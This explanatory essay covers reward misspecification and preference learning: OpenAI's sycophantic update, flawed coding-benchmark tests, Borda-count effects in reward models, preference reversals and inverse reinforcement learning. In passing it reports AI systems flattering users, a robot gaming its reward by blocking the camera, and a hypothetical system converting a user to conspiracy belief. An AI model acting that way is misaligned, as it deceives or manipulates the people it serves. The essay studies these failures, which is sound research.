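In May, OpenAI explained more fully that the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a thumbs-up records how an answer feels to the user at the time, and people may well enjoy praise that does them no good. According to the passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*,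 the changes also weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Merely adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 4 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of one quarter, the frank answer still leads by 1 point. At three quarters, the flattering answer leads by 1 point, even though the main reward hasn't changed and nobody has decided that flattery is good.

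OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the automatic evaluations did not detect it and that the testers had instructions to look at tone and style but not specifically at sycophancy. Some testers still found the model slightly "off". OpenAI then compared the new model with the old one on a small number of users, got good results and released the new model.

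That comparison was a weak check on this particular fault. OpenAI says such trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up could be expected to do well on them, whether or not its answers were better. The testers' informal impressions, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", were more independent of that feedback, and in this case they were more accurate than the trial results.

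The evidence for the cause is OpenAI's own early assessment, which said only that each change "may have played a part". The case better supports the narrower point that a developer with a very large number of users and several layers of testing could not tell from its measurements that an update had made the model worse.

### Judges who disagree, and judges who cannot see

Verdicts from more careful judges are a useful measure of the true objective only if the judges largely agree, and how far they agree depends on the question. In the robot study described earlier, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two researchers rated how fully each robot had completed its task and how natural its behavior was, meaning whether it had done the task in the way the rater expected. Their completion ratings had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell exactly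 together, but their naturalness ratings had a correlation of only 0.54.

The raters had no trouble recognizing gross failures. Of their 73 ratings of how naturally the humanoid robots moved, 70 were zero, and they were highly confident in all 73. They were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings for the robot-arm tasks and 47% for robots that assist patients. Raters from outside the research team might well agree even less. The pattern also suggests that judging may get harder as systems improve, because the obvious failures disappear and the remaining differences are in how a task is done.

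Disagreement between raters limits how well anyone can check a reward. If two raters often differ about which of two clips is more natural, no score can match both raters, and a designer cannot tell whether a mismatch comes from a bad score or an unusual rater.

Judges can also agree and still be wrong, because they see only what the camera shows. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2017 example in which a robot that was supposed to grasp a ball instead learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it seemed to be holding the ball. The reward accurately reflected how the picture looked, so asking ten more people to judge the same picture would not have corrected the error.

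A related fault, which the robots did not cause, arose in the work on robot rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that a model used to judge video clips gave scores to clips whose camera angle hid the result. The researchers noticed this when they watched the clips, and they made new videos. They also found that some task descriptions were inaccurate, so both the statement of the objective and the evidence for judging it were faulty. They recommend giving such models the measurements that the task depends on, such as the robot's speed if the task is to run fast. This should help, but someone has to know which measurements to include.

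### Tests of program correctness

Programming seems to avoid most of these problems, because automatic tests give a result within minutes without relying on anyone's opinion. Developers use such tests both as rewards and in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of problems from real software projects. It examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a particular function name that the task never specified. The proportion does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that models often failed, and flawed tests cause failures. But the 138 problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so even if all the others were sound, about one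 problem in six would be flawed. In another 2026 audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, are broken.

These were errors in measuring models, and they don't show how many of the tests used in training are wrong. But a test with the same fault would do more damage as a reward. A correct program would get no reward, and training would favour whatever the test accepted, including lucky guesses about what its author had in mind. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that the model was bad at programming. To discover the fault, somebody has to compare the test with the task's requirements, which takes the expert judgement that automatic tests are supposed to make unnecessary.

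## What if there is no single, fixed objective to match?

A programmer can fix a faulty test by comparing it with the task's requirements, if those are definite. A chatbot serves millions of people who want different things, and their wishes may change as they use it. On some questions they may have no preference until somebody asks for one. In these cases there may be no true objective for better measurement to find.

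### Pooling the judgements of people who disagree

Suppose a chatbot can answer a request in three ways, A, B and C. From best to worst, 60% of people rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The developers collect comparisons from everyone and fit one reward model. A would beat either B or C by 60% to 40% in a vote, but the reward model gives B the highest score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks options by their Borda count, which gives an option one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. If 60% of people rank three options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then A gets 2 points from the 60% and none from the rest, which averages 1.2. B gets 1 point from the 60% and 2 from the 40%, which averages 1.4. The reward model therefore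 ranks B above A, although 60% of people prefer A.

| Answer | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Borda score | Fitted reward (C set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 0 |

This happens because the Bradley-Terry model has only one score per answer to adjust, and the average penalty is lowest when each answer's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. But predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong. In this example, the best-fitting scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. More comparisons won't correct this, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data spread evenly over all pairs.

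B is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. But if the developers drop C from the comparisons, A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. The majority can also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which lowers B's score to 0.8 and raises C's to 1.0, leaving A ahead with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators, the people who supply the comparisons, can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

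*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains some rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers meant to choose one. It also notes that the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes while developers collect the data.

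Comparisons also omit how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises mostly well-off students on applying to college. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning it adds an average of 1.2 units per user, even though 80% of users would prefer an answer that leaves it out.

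Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone. The ranking is still correct if disagreement acts like random noise with the same distribution for every option, but it can be wrong when some people have much more at stake than others. Using averages is also risky because they favour whoever has the most extreme preferences.

### Learning a range of values

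Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to keep the disagreement in the reward model. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of values instead of one score. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model predicts choices by

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A large σ suggests that people disagree about an answer, or that they judged it by different standards. A second version, called categorical, spreads probability over a fixed set of possible values.

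They tested both on comparisons published by the AI developer Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the models did not receive this information. The bell-curve model still detected the mixture. The answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in value when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone, and only 53% on both.

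The next test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the reward models scored a safe response and a harmful one.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with human choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
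| Categorical, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, both, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Cautious scoring rates each answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution. The whole improvement came from this step, since the categorical model did worse than the standard one without it. Cautious scoring also affects whose view prevails, because it gives most weight to the standard by which an answer looks worst. That is sensible for requests for dangerous help, but on a political question, where every frank answer has strong critics, it could favour the blandest reply. The test measured only which responses the reward models scored higher, not how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

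Later work has tried to represent disagreement more accurately. Different bell curves can predict the same choices. For example, a gap of 1 between the means with a combined spread of 2 gives the same 69% preference as a gap of 0.5 with a combined spread of 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this ambiguity by adding rough quality labels, such as good, normal or bad. A bell curve also has only one peak, so it describes a public split into two camps poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows several peaks, and its model produced them more often on examples where human raters were more divided.

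Such tests need each person's ratings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes how HelpSteer2, a public set of ratings, at first contained only the average of five annotators' scores and later included the individual scores. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a personal reward for each annotator as a weighted mixture of a few shared rewards, and uses these personal rewards to represent potential jury members.

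If people disagree about tone or length, a developer can tune a separate chatbot to each user's reward and doesn't need a common objective. But when a chatbot's answer to one user affects someone else, the developer needs a rule for combining their rewards, and the rewards don't determine which rule to use.

### When the system can change what people want

Even a system with a single user may have to choose among several sets of preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the usual decision problem. Each state of mind has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same action can therefore earn different rewards depending on which state's reward function is used to evaluate it.

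Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him some or do nothing. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then rates each further showing at +100. If doing nothing earns 0, the best policy for a system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them is to convert him, because that earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, and more if it continues.

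Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems where a person has two states of mind and can't return to the first after changing to the second. If the system can sustain a higher average reward after the change than without it, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough period.

Optimizing for Bob's original preferences protects him if he starts as a sceptic. But if he was already a believer when the developers learned his reward, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he begins to doubt. Serving a person's original preferences can also lead to a change that the person comes to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though he rates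 every step at −10 once he is a poet.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences should count.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system converts Bob |
| Those the person has at the end | It converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| Those the person has at the start | It keeps a believer believing, and pushes Derek into poetry |
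| Those of the moment, looking only one step ahead | It recommends clickbait, which pleases at once and erodes trust later |
| Those the person would have had without the system | It cannot help people improve on that course, and may still push Derek |
| Those of each moment, with all influence on preferences forbidden | In most of the examples it does nothing |
| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to justify the choice, and the system may still push people away from that set |
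| All sets the person could come to have, each with a veto over doing worse than inaction | In Bob's case it does nothing |

The last of these permits influence if every possible self would accept it. A tutor who changes a pupil's tastes might meet that standard, but no showing does in Bob's case, because his two selves disagree about every one.

A formula cannot always separate good influence from bad, because the same numbers can describe either. If the example were about a child who resents piano practice at first and then comes to love it, rather than about conspiracy theories, many people would want the system to persist. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a problem sometimes cannot determine the right objective. They also suggest that standard chatbot training resembles the second row of the table, because annotators judge an answer after reading it.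 Training may then reward flattery, false authority or hidden information if these win the annotator over.

The examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real users. In many tasks, the same policy is best under every set of preferences the person might come to have, so it doesn't matter which set counts. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about the harder cases too. People help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of which wishes should count, and an assistant might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs. On this view, designers should stop looking for a uniquely optimal policy, but they still have to decide which kinds of influence to allow.

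### Preferences formed by the question

Psychologists have long had evidence that people don't always have definite preferences, even at a single moment. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* illustrates this with two bets, a 28 in 36 chance of winning $10, worth $7.78 on average, and a 3 in 36 chance of winning $100, worth $8.33 on average. Most people choose the safer bet, but when they price the bets separately, most put a higher price on the riskier one.

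In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) demonstrated this pattern, called preference reversal, in three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students first chose between paired bets and later bid for each bet separately. Those who had chosen the safer bet often bid more for the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they report the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

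Reversals also occur without gambling. In *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making*, participants chose a smaller, sooner sum over a larger, later one 74% of the time but bid more for the sooner sum only 31% of the time. Whether a developer concludes that most people are impatient would therefore depend on whether they recorded choices or bids.

Two equivalent questions can lead people to rank the same options in opposite orders. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense such preferences exist and concludes that people often construct them while answering. They may therefore have had no earlier preference to be mistaken about. The evidence doesn't show that all preferences are constructed this way. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* reports frequent reversals, sometimes above 50%, with pairs that researchers designed to produce them.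 The two bets in the illustration are nearly equal in value, but few people would reverse a preference for $100 over $10.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for similar instability in the feedback that developers use for chatbots. One of their two datasets was PRISM, which *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes as covering 1,500 people from 75 countries. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. In 20% of the pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

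In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Most ratings were fairly stable across the pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, with 71% differing by 15 points or less, but 17% differed by more than 30.

Random instability would matter less, because it averages out over many people. But in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests an average of 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This does not prove that the consistent group was right, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting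 such annotators produces better reward models.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unstable answer. If someone prefers A in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind each time, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. Ratings of a greeting that range from 10 to 100 probably contain no preference, and fitting a reward to them only teaches the model noise. Of 44 cases in which people contradicted themselves about identical items, the researchers put 14 in the first group and 25 in the second. The sample is small and the sorting required judgement, but it is easy to follow their suggestion of repeating a few questions to see whether the answers hold.

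### Norms in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target even when they are stable. A preference records only that someone ranks one option above another. It follows from the person's reasons and values, such as honesty or health, and without knowing them, nobody can tell how the preference should extend to a new case.

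Some preferences may also be incomplete. Suppose a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom. They may find neither option better and yet not consider them equal. If the options were equal, a slightly higher income in one country would decide the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A reward function cannot represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

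Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose to align each system with norms suited to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, which means helping the would-be emigrant understand the choice without pretending to know the answer, and refusing to harm others on a user's behalf. The people affected should negotiate these standards. Suppose most users would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their enjoyment favours building it, but a fair agreement might give the copyright holders a veto.

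The proposal is closer to current practice than it sounds. Annotators usually judge responses on qualities such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and they do so on behalf of users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these judgments are evidence about a standard, and that developers are wrong to describe them as the annotators' own preferences.

The case for preferences is partly theoretical. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if every person's preferences, and the system's, satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its objective must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

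U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem also requires people to have the same beliefs, and it doesn't determine the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject its starting point because people with incomplete preferences don't satisfy the axioms. They also doubt that utilities can be compared between people without a further moral argument.

A more practical defence of reward functions is that they summarise preferences compactly. A complete list of someone's comparisons would be impossibly long and would offer little guidance in a new situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this argument, and accept learned rewards for limited tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality or correctness against length. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly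 better than another. For such tasks, a developer can retune a reward towards people's preferences without first settling what preferences are.

For a general assistant, norms narrow the question, but people disagree about norms too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on rules is easier than agreeing on one scale for all consequences, and that a system could follow the rules people would accept if they negotiated. But someone then has to predict the outcome of a negotiation that never took place. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that annotators may also understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Consistency checks won't reveal this, because each annotator can apply their own meaning consistently. If developers pool these judgements into a single reward model in the usual way, they settle the disagreement by Borda count.

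## How much can behaviour reveal about the objective behind it?

If someone has a single, settled objective but can't write it down, an observer may still be able to infer it from what she does. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain her behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to work on control systems in 1964. They also explain why an observer might want the reward and not just a copy of the behaviour, which is useful only while circumstances stay the same. Knowing the reward lets the observer predict what the person would do if circumstances changed.

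Inferring an objective from behaviour requires a behavioural model, an assumed link between what someone wants and what she does. No simple model describes people exactly, but even with the right model and unlimited data, several reward functions may fit the data equally well. Researchers call this partial identifiability.

### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell described the most extreme case in 2000. They assumed that the person always acts optimally, so a reward fits her behaviour if, in every state, no other action would lead to a higher return than the one she takes. A constant reward fits any behaviour because it makes all actions equally good. Her behaviour therefore can't rule out that she is indifferent to everything.

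Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the constant reward as a technicality. Someone who is truly indifferent could behave in any way, so they require a method to find the right reward only for people who are not indifferent. Other ambiguities remain. The tidy cleaning robot collects the dirt once and then waits, which could be explained by a reward of 1 for every step that begins with a clean floor, or by a reward that gives 1 point for collecting dirt and deducts 2 for spilling it. Both rewards lead to the same behaviour in the robot's room. But in a house where children drop crumbs, the first gives the robot a reason to shut the kitchen door and keep the crumbs out, while under the second it should leave the door open, because it gets a point for collecting each new mess.

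Whether such an ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. Treat a source of data as a function f, so that a person with reward R produces the data f(R). All the rewards that would produce the same data form a group. Unlimited data tell the observer which group contains the true reward, but not which member it is. Now let g(R) be whatever the observer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy for a new robot. The ambiguity is harmless if

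f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

in other words, if all the members of a group give the same answer. The two rewards for the tidy robot pass this test if the new robot will work in the same room, and fail it if it will work in the house with children. A better algorithm can't help, because anything it computes from the data will be the same for every reward in the group.

### What mistakes reveal

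An observer can learn little from perfect behaviour about how much each outcome matters. If a driver never crashes, the observer can conclude that crashing isn't worth it to her, but a penalty of 2,000 points may explain her driving just as well as one of 2 million.

People who make mistakes can be more informative. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often than worse ones, according to the formula

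probability of action a in state s = exp(βQ(s, a)) / sum of exp(βQ(s, b)) over all actions b

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. With two actions and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. An observer who knows β can therefore work out the differences in Q between actions from how often the person chooses each one.

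This relies heavily on unlimited data. With β = 1, a gap of 10 points produces one mistake in about 22,000 choices, and a gap of 20 produces one in about 485 million. No real record of driving would be long enough to estimate a large penalty this way. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much limited data can reveal.

Even with unlimited data, an observer of Boltzmann-rational behaviour can't tell how the reward divides between the present step and later ones, or how it divides among the possible outcomes of a single step.

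### Potential shaping

To move reward between steps without affecting behaviour, give each state s a number P(s), called its potential, and change the reward for going from s to s′ as follows:

new reward = R + γP(s′) − P(s)

A chain of three states, start, middle and goal, with a discount factor of 0.9 can illustrate potential shaping. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and every other step gives a reward of 0. The middle state has a potential of 5, and the other two have a potential of 0.

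| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Return from the start | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 |

The potential adds reward when the person enters the middle state and subtracts an offsetting amount when she leaves. She can't gain by staying there either. Each step of waiting adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 to her reward, for a discounted total of −5 if she waits forever. Discounted by one more step, that becomes −4.5, which cancels the 4.5 she received on entering, so her return is 0, as it is under the original reward.

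Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, P(s), so it never changes which action is best or how much better it is than the others. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Designers can therefore use it to add hints safely, whereas the hints in Hungry Thirsty often changed the best policy.

The same fact limits what an observer can learn about the reward from behaviour. Cao and colleagues measure this limit by counting how many numbers behaviour leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on the state and action consists of n × k numbers. The frequencies of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n undetermined, one potential per state. In the cleaning robot's room, the reward has six numbers and behaviour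 supplies four, so two remain undetermined.

This also makes a learned reward hard to check by reading it. Anyone who looked at the shaped rewards for the chain would think the person likes the middle state and dreads the goal, although she only wants to reach the goal.

### Redistribution over next states

The second ambiguity arises when an action has several possible outcomes. A gamble that pays +10 or −10 at even odds is worth 0 on average, and so is one that pays +400 or −400, or 0 either way. A person who maximises her expected return treats all three the same, so her behaviour doesn't reveal which one she faces. Skalse and colleagues call changing the rewards in this way redistribution over next states. The reward for each outcome can change as long as the action's average stays the same, and an outcome that never occurs can have any reward.

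Comparisons can remove this ambiguity, because the person judges outcomes after seeing them. If she compares winning the gamble with losing it, she will usually prefer winning, and how often she does so shows how much more she values it. Skalse and colleagues work out what several kinds of data leave undetermined, assuming in each case unlimited data from one environment.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
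|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Shaping, redistribution, and much about how bad the rejected actions are |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of action | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
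| Error-free comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | The scale of the rewards, sometimes more, and the rewards for impossible steps |

Error-free comparisons can reveal less than noisy ones, because someone who never errs shows only the order of the outcomes. Suppose she ranks three outcomes as bad, middling and good, and we set the bad one at 0 and the middling one at 1. An even chance of the good or the bad outcome is better than the middling one for certain if the good outcome is worth more than 2, and worse if it is worth less. Her ranking is the same in both cases. Noisy choices also reveal the size of the gaps between outcomes if the noise has exactly the Boltzmann form, but many other kinds of noise don't.

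The most informative row in the table is an idealisation, because it includes comparisons between a single step and no step at all, which nobody would normally ask a person to make. In chatbot training, people usually compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices can't show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

### Using a learned reward in a new setting

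The ambiguity of a person's behaviour does no harm if the system will work in the same environment where she was observed. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that every reward that fits the data has the same best policies in that environment. This holds for optimal behaviour, for Boltzmann-rational behaviour, and for a third standard model that favours flexible plans, such as a direct train over a slightly faster route with tight connections.

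The last two models guarantee more. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and a change of scale. Every reward that fits Boltzmann-rational behaviour therefore ranks all policies as the true reward does. According to the earlier theorem about hackable rewards, a proxy that can never mislead must rank policies this way. So an observer could in principle obtain a safe proxy without anyone writing down the objective, provided that the behavioural model is right, the data are unlimited and the environment stays the same. Rewards that fit optimal behaviour are guaranteed only to share the true reward's best policies, which is less useful if training stops before it finds one.

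A change of environment can undo this. Suppose the odds of the gamble change from 50:50 to 90:10 in favour of winning. If the true payoffs are +10 and −10, the gamble is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. A system that learned a reward of 0 for both outcomes will still value the gamble at 0 and turn it down for a certain gain of 1. Conversely, if the person doesn't care about either outcome but the system learned +10 and −10, it will give up a certain gain of almost 8 to take a gamble that is worth nothing to her.

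Skalse and colleagues prove that the error can be as large as one likes. With two outcomes, the reason is simple algebra. Let the first outcome have probability p where the observer collects the data and q where the system will work, and let the learned rewards for the two outcomes be x and y. The data require only that

px + (1 − p)y = m

where m is the true average. Now choose any number L at all. As long as p and q differ, some x and y satisfy this equation and also

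qx + (1 − q)y = L.

The learned reward can therefore fit the data perfectly and still assign any value to the gamble in the new environment. The theorem establishes this for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. This matters in practice because developers often train robots in simulators that differ slightly from the real world.

The theorem describes what can happen, but a small change in the odds does much damage only if the payoffs are large. If the odds move only from 50:50 to 51:49, the payoffs would have to be +400 and −400 for the learned reward to value the gamble at 8. If the observer knows that no outcome is worth more than 10 points either way, the gamble's true value at the new odds can't be more than 0.2 from zero. Such a limit is an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour, so it needs its own justification.

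The result also requires that the reward can depend on the outcome of an action. Many researchers let it depend only on the state and the action, which rules out redistribution. This assumption is convenient but false for a gambler, whose reward depends on whether the bet wins. Skalse and Abate note that one can always replace the rewards for the outcomes with their average, but the replacement is equivalent only for one set of odds. They conclude that none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee that a learned reward will work in new environments.

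### Watching the same person in several environments

An observer who can't learn enough about the objective in one environment may learn more in another. Someone who also watched our gambler at 90:10 odds would find that she values the gamble at 8, and only payoffs of +10 and −10 fit both observations. Skalse and colleagues point out that different kinds of data from a single environment mostly have the same ambiguities, so varying the environment is often more useful than adding another kind of data.

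Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze. An agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's behaviour shows that it values y too. In a further maze, it chooses to reach y in 4 steps rather than x in 11. If its discount factor were 0.9, y would have to be worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of what x is worth.

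If the experimenter can build any environment at all, a few are enough. Amin and Singh's method has two stages:

1. It finds the best and worst states by pairing off the candidates. In each pair, the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state, and its choice shows which it prefers. Every round halves the number of candidates.
2. It offers the agent a choice, in each remaining state, between staying there and a gamble on the best and worst states. If the agent takes the gamble, the next environment makes the odds worse, and if it stays, the next makes them better. Each round halves the uncertainty about the value of every state at once.

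With 100 states, it takes about 7 environments to find the best state, 7 more to find the worst, and another 7 to determine the other states' values to within 1% of the gap between the best and worst, or about 21 in total. In general, the number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the desired precision.

Afterwards the observer knows everything except the zero point and the unit of measurement, so they can't tell state values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh compare this to counting money in dollars or cents. The choice of zero point and unit doesn't change what the agent should do in any environment. However, they assume that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state. They also assume that the experimenter can arrange any transitions, which they call unrealistic.

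They therefore also tested a weaker experimenter, who could only place walls in a simulated 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. After one maze, the best estimate was still off by more than 5 points on its worst square. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible, the worst error was 0.27. The better of two methods that drew mazes at random had a worst error of 0.97, which is large enough to confuse a square worth 1 point with an empty one.

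Cao and colleagues need far fewer environments because they assume a noisier agent, whose mistakes reveal how strong its preferences are. Their agents maximise return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, the third behavioural model mentioned above. For these agents, two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. The agents in both environments must have the same reward, and the observer must know their policies, their discount factors, the size of the bonus and the effects of every action. The reward may depend on the state and the action but not on the outcome, so the problem with the gamble can't arise.

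The two environments must also differ in the right way. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the method fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same wrong reward. A second room that works exactly like the first therefore doesn't help. The second environment can, however, be the same room with a different discount factor. If one cleaning robot discounts at 0.9 and another at 0.5, watching both in that room is enough to find all six numbers, up to a constant added to each. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also analyses experts who differ only in their discount factors, and extends the approach to three environments.

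With real data, two environments that barely differ are little better than one. If the second gamble has odds of 90:10 and the observer misjudges its value by 0.1, the estimated payoffs shift by about 0.13. At odds of 51:49, the same error shifts them by 5. Cao and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own method, since estimating policies from a finite record introduces small errors.

Observing the person under a deadline can replace observing her in a second environment. On the last step, she has no future to consider, so her choices reveal her immediate rewards. Comparing these choices with her earlier ones shows how much she values each state for what it leads to. Cao and colleagues prove that this can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same at every step, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the person's actions give her enough control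 over where she goes. For the cleaning robot, repeated observations of a two-step task would be enough.

### When the person discounts differently

A reward learned from one person can mislead a system that weighs the future differently, even in the same environment. For example, the shaped reward for the chain perfectly explains the behaviour of someone with a discount factor of 0.9. A system with a factor of 0.85 reaches the middle state, where it can enter the goal for −4 or wait forever at −0.5 per step, a discounted total of only −3.33. It therefore waits forever, although it would have entered the goal under the original reward.

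People may not have a constant discount factor at all. Many behavioural studies suggest that they discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym membership, using k = 1. Buying it costs 1 point, exercising costs 16, and the benefit, one step later, is worth 30. Going home is worth 0 at any time. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at

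−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so it seems worthwhile. Once she is at the gym, the value of exercising is

−16 + 30/2 = −1,

and she would rather go home. Only exponential discounting, with weights of γᵗ, never produces such reversals.

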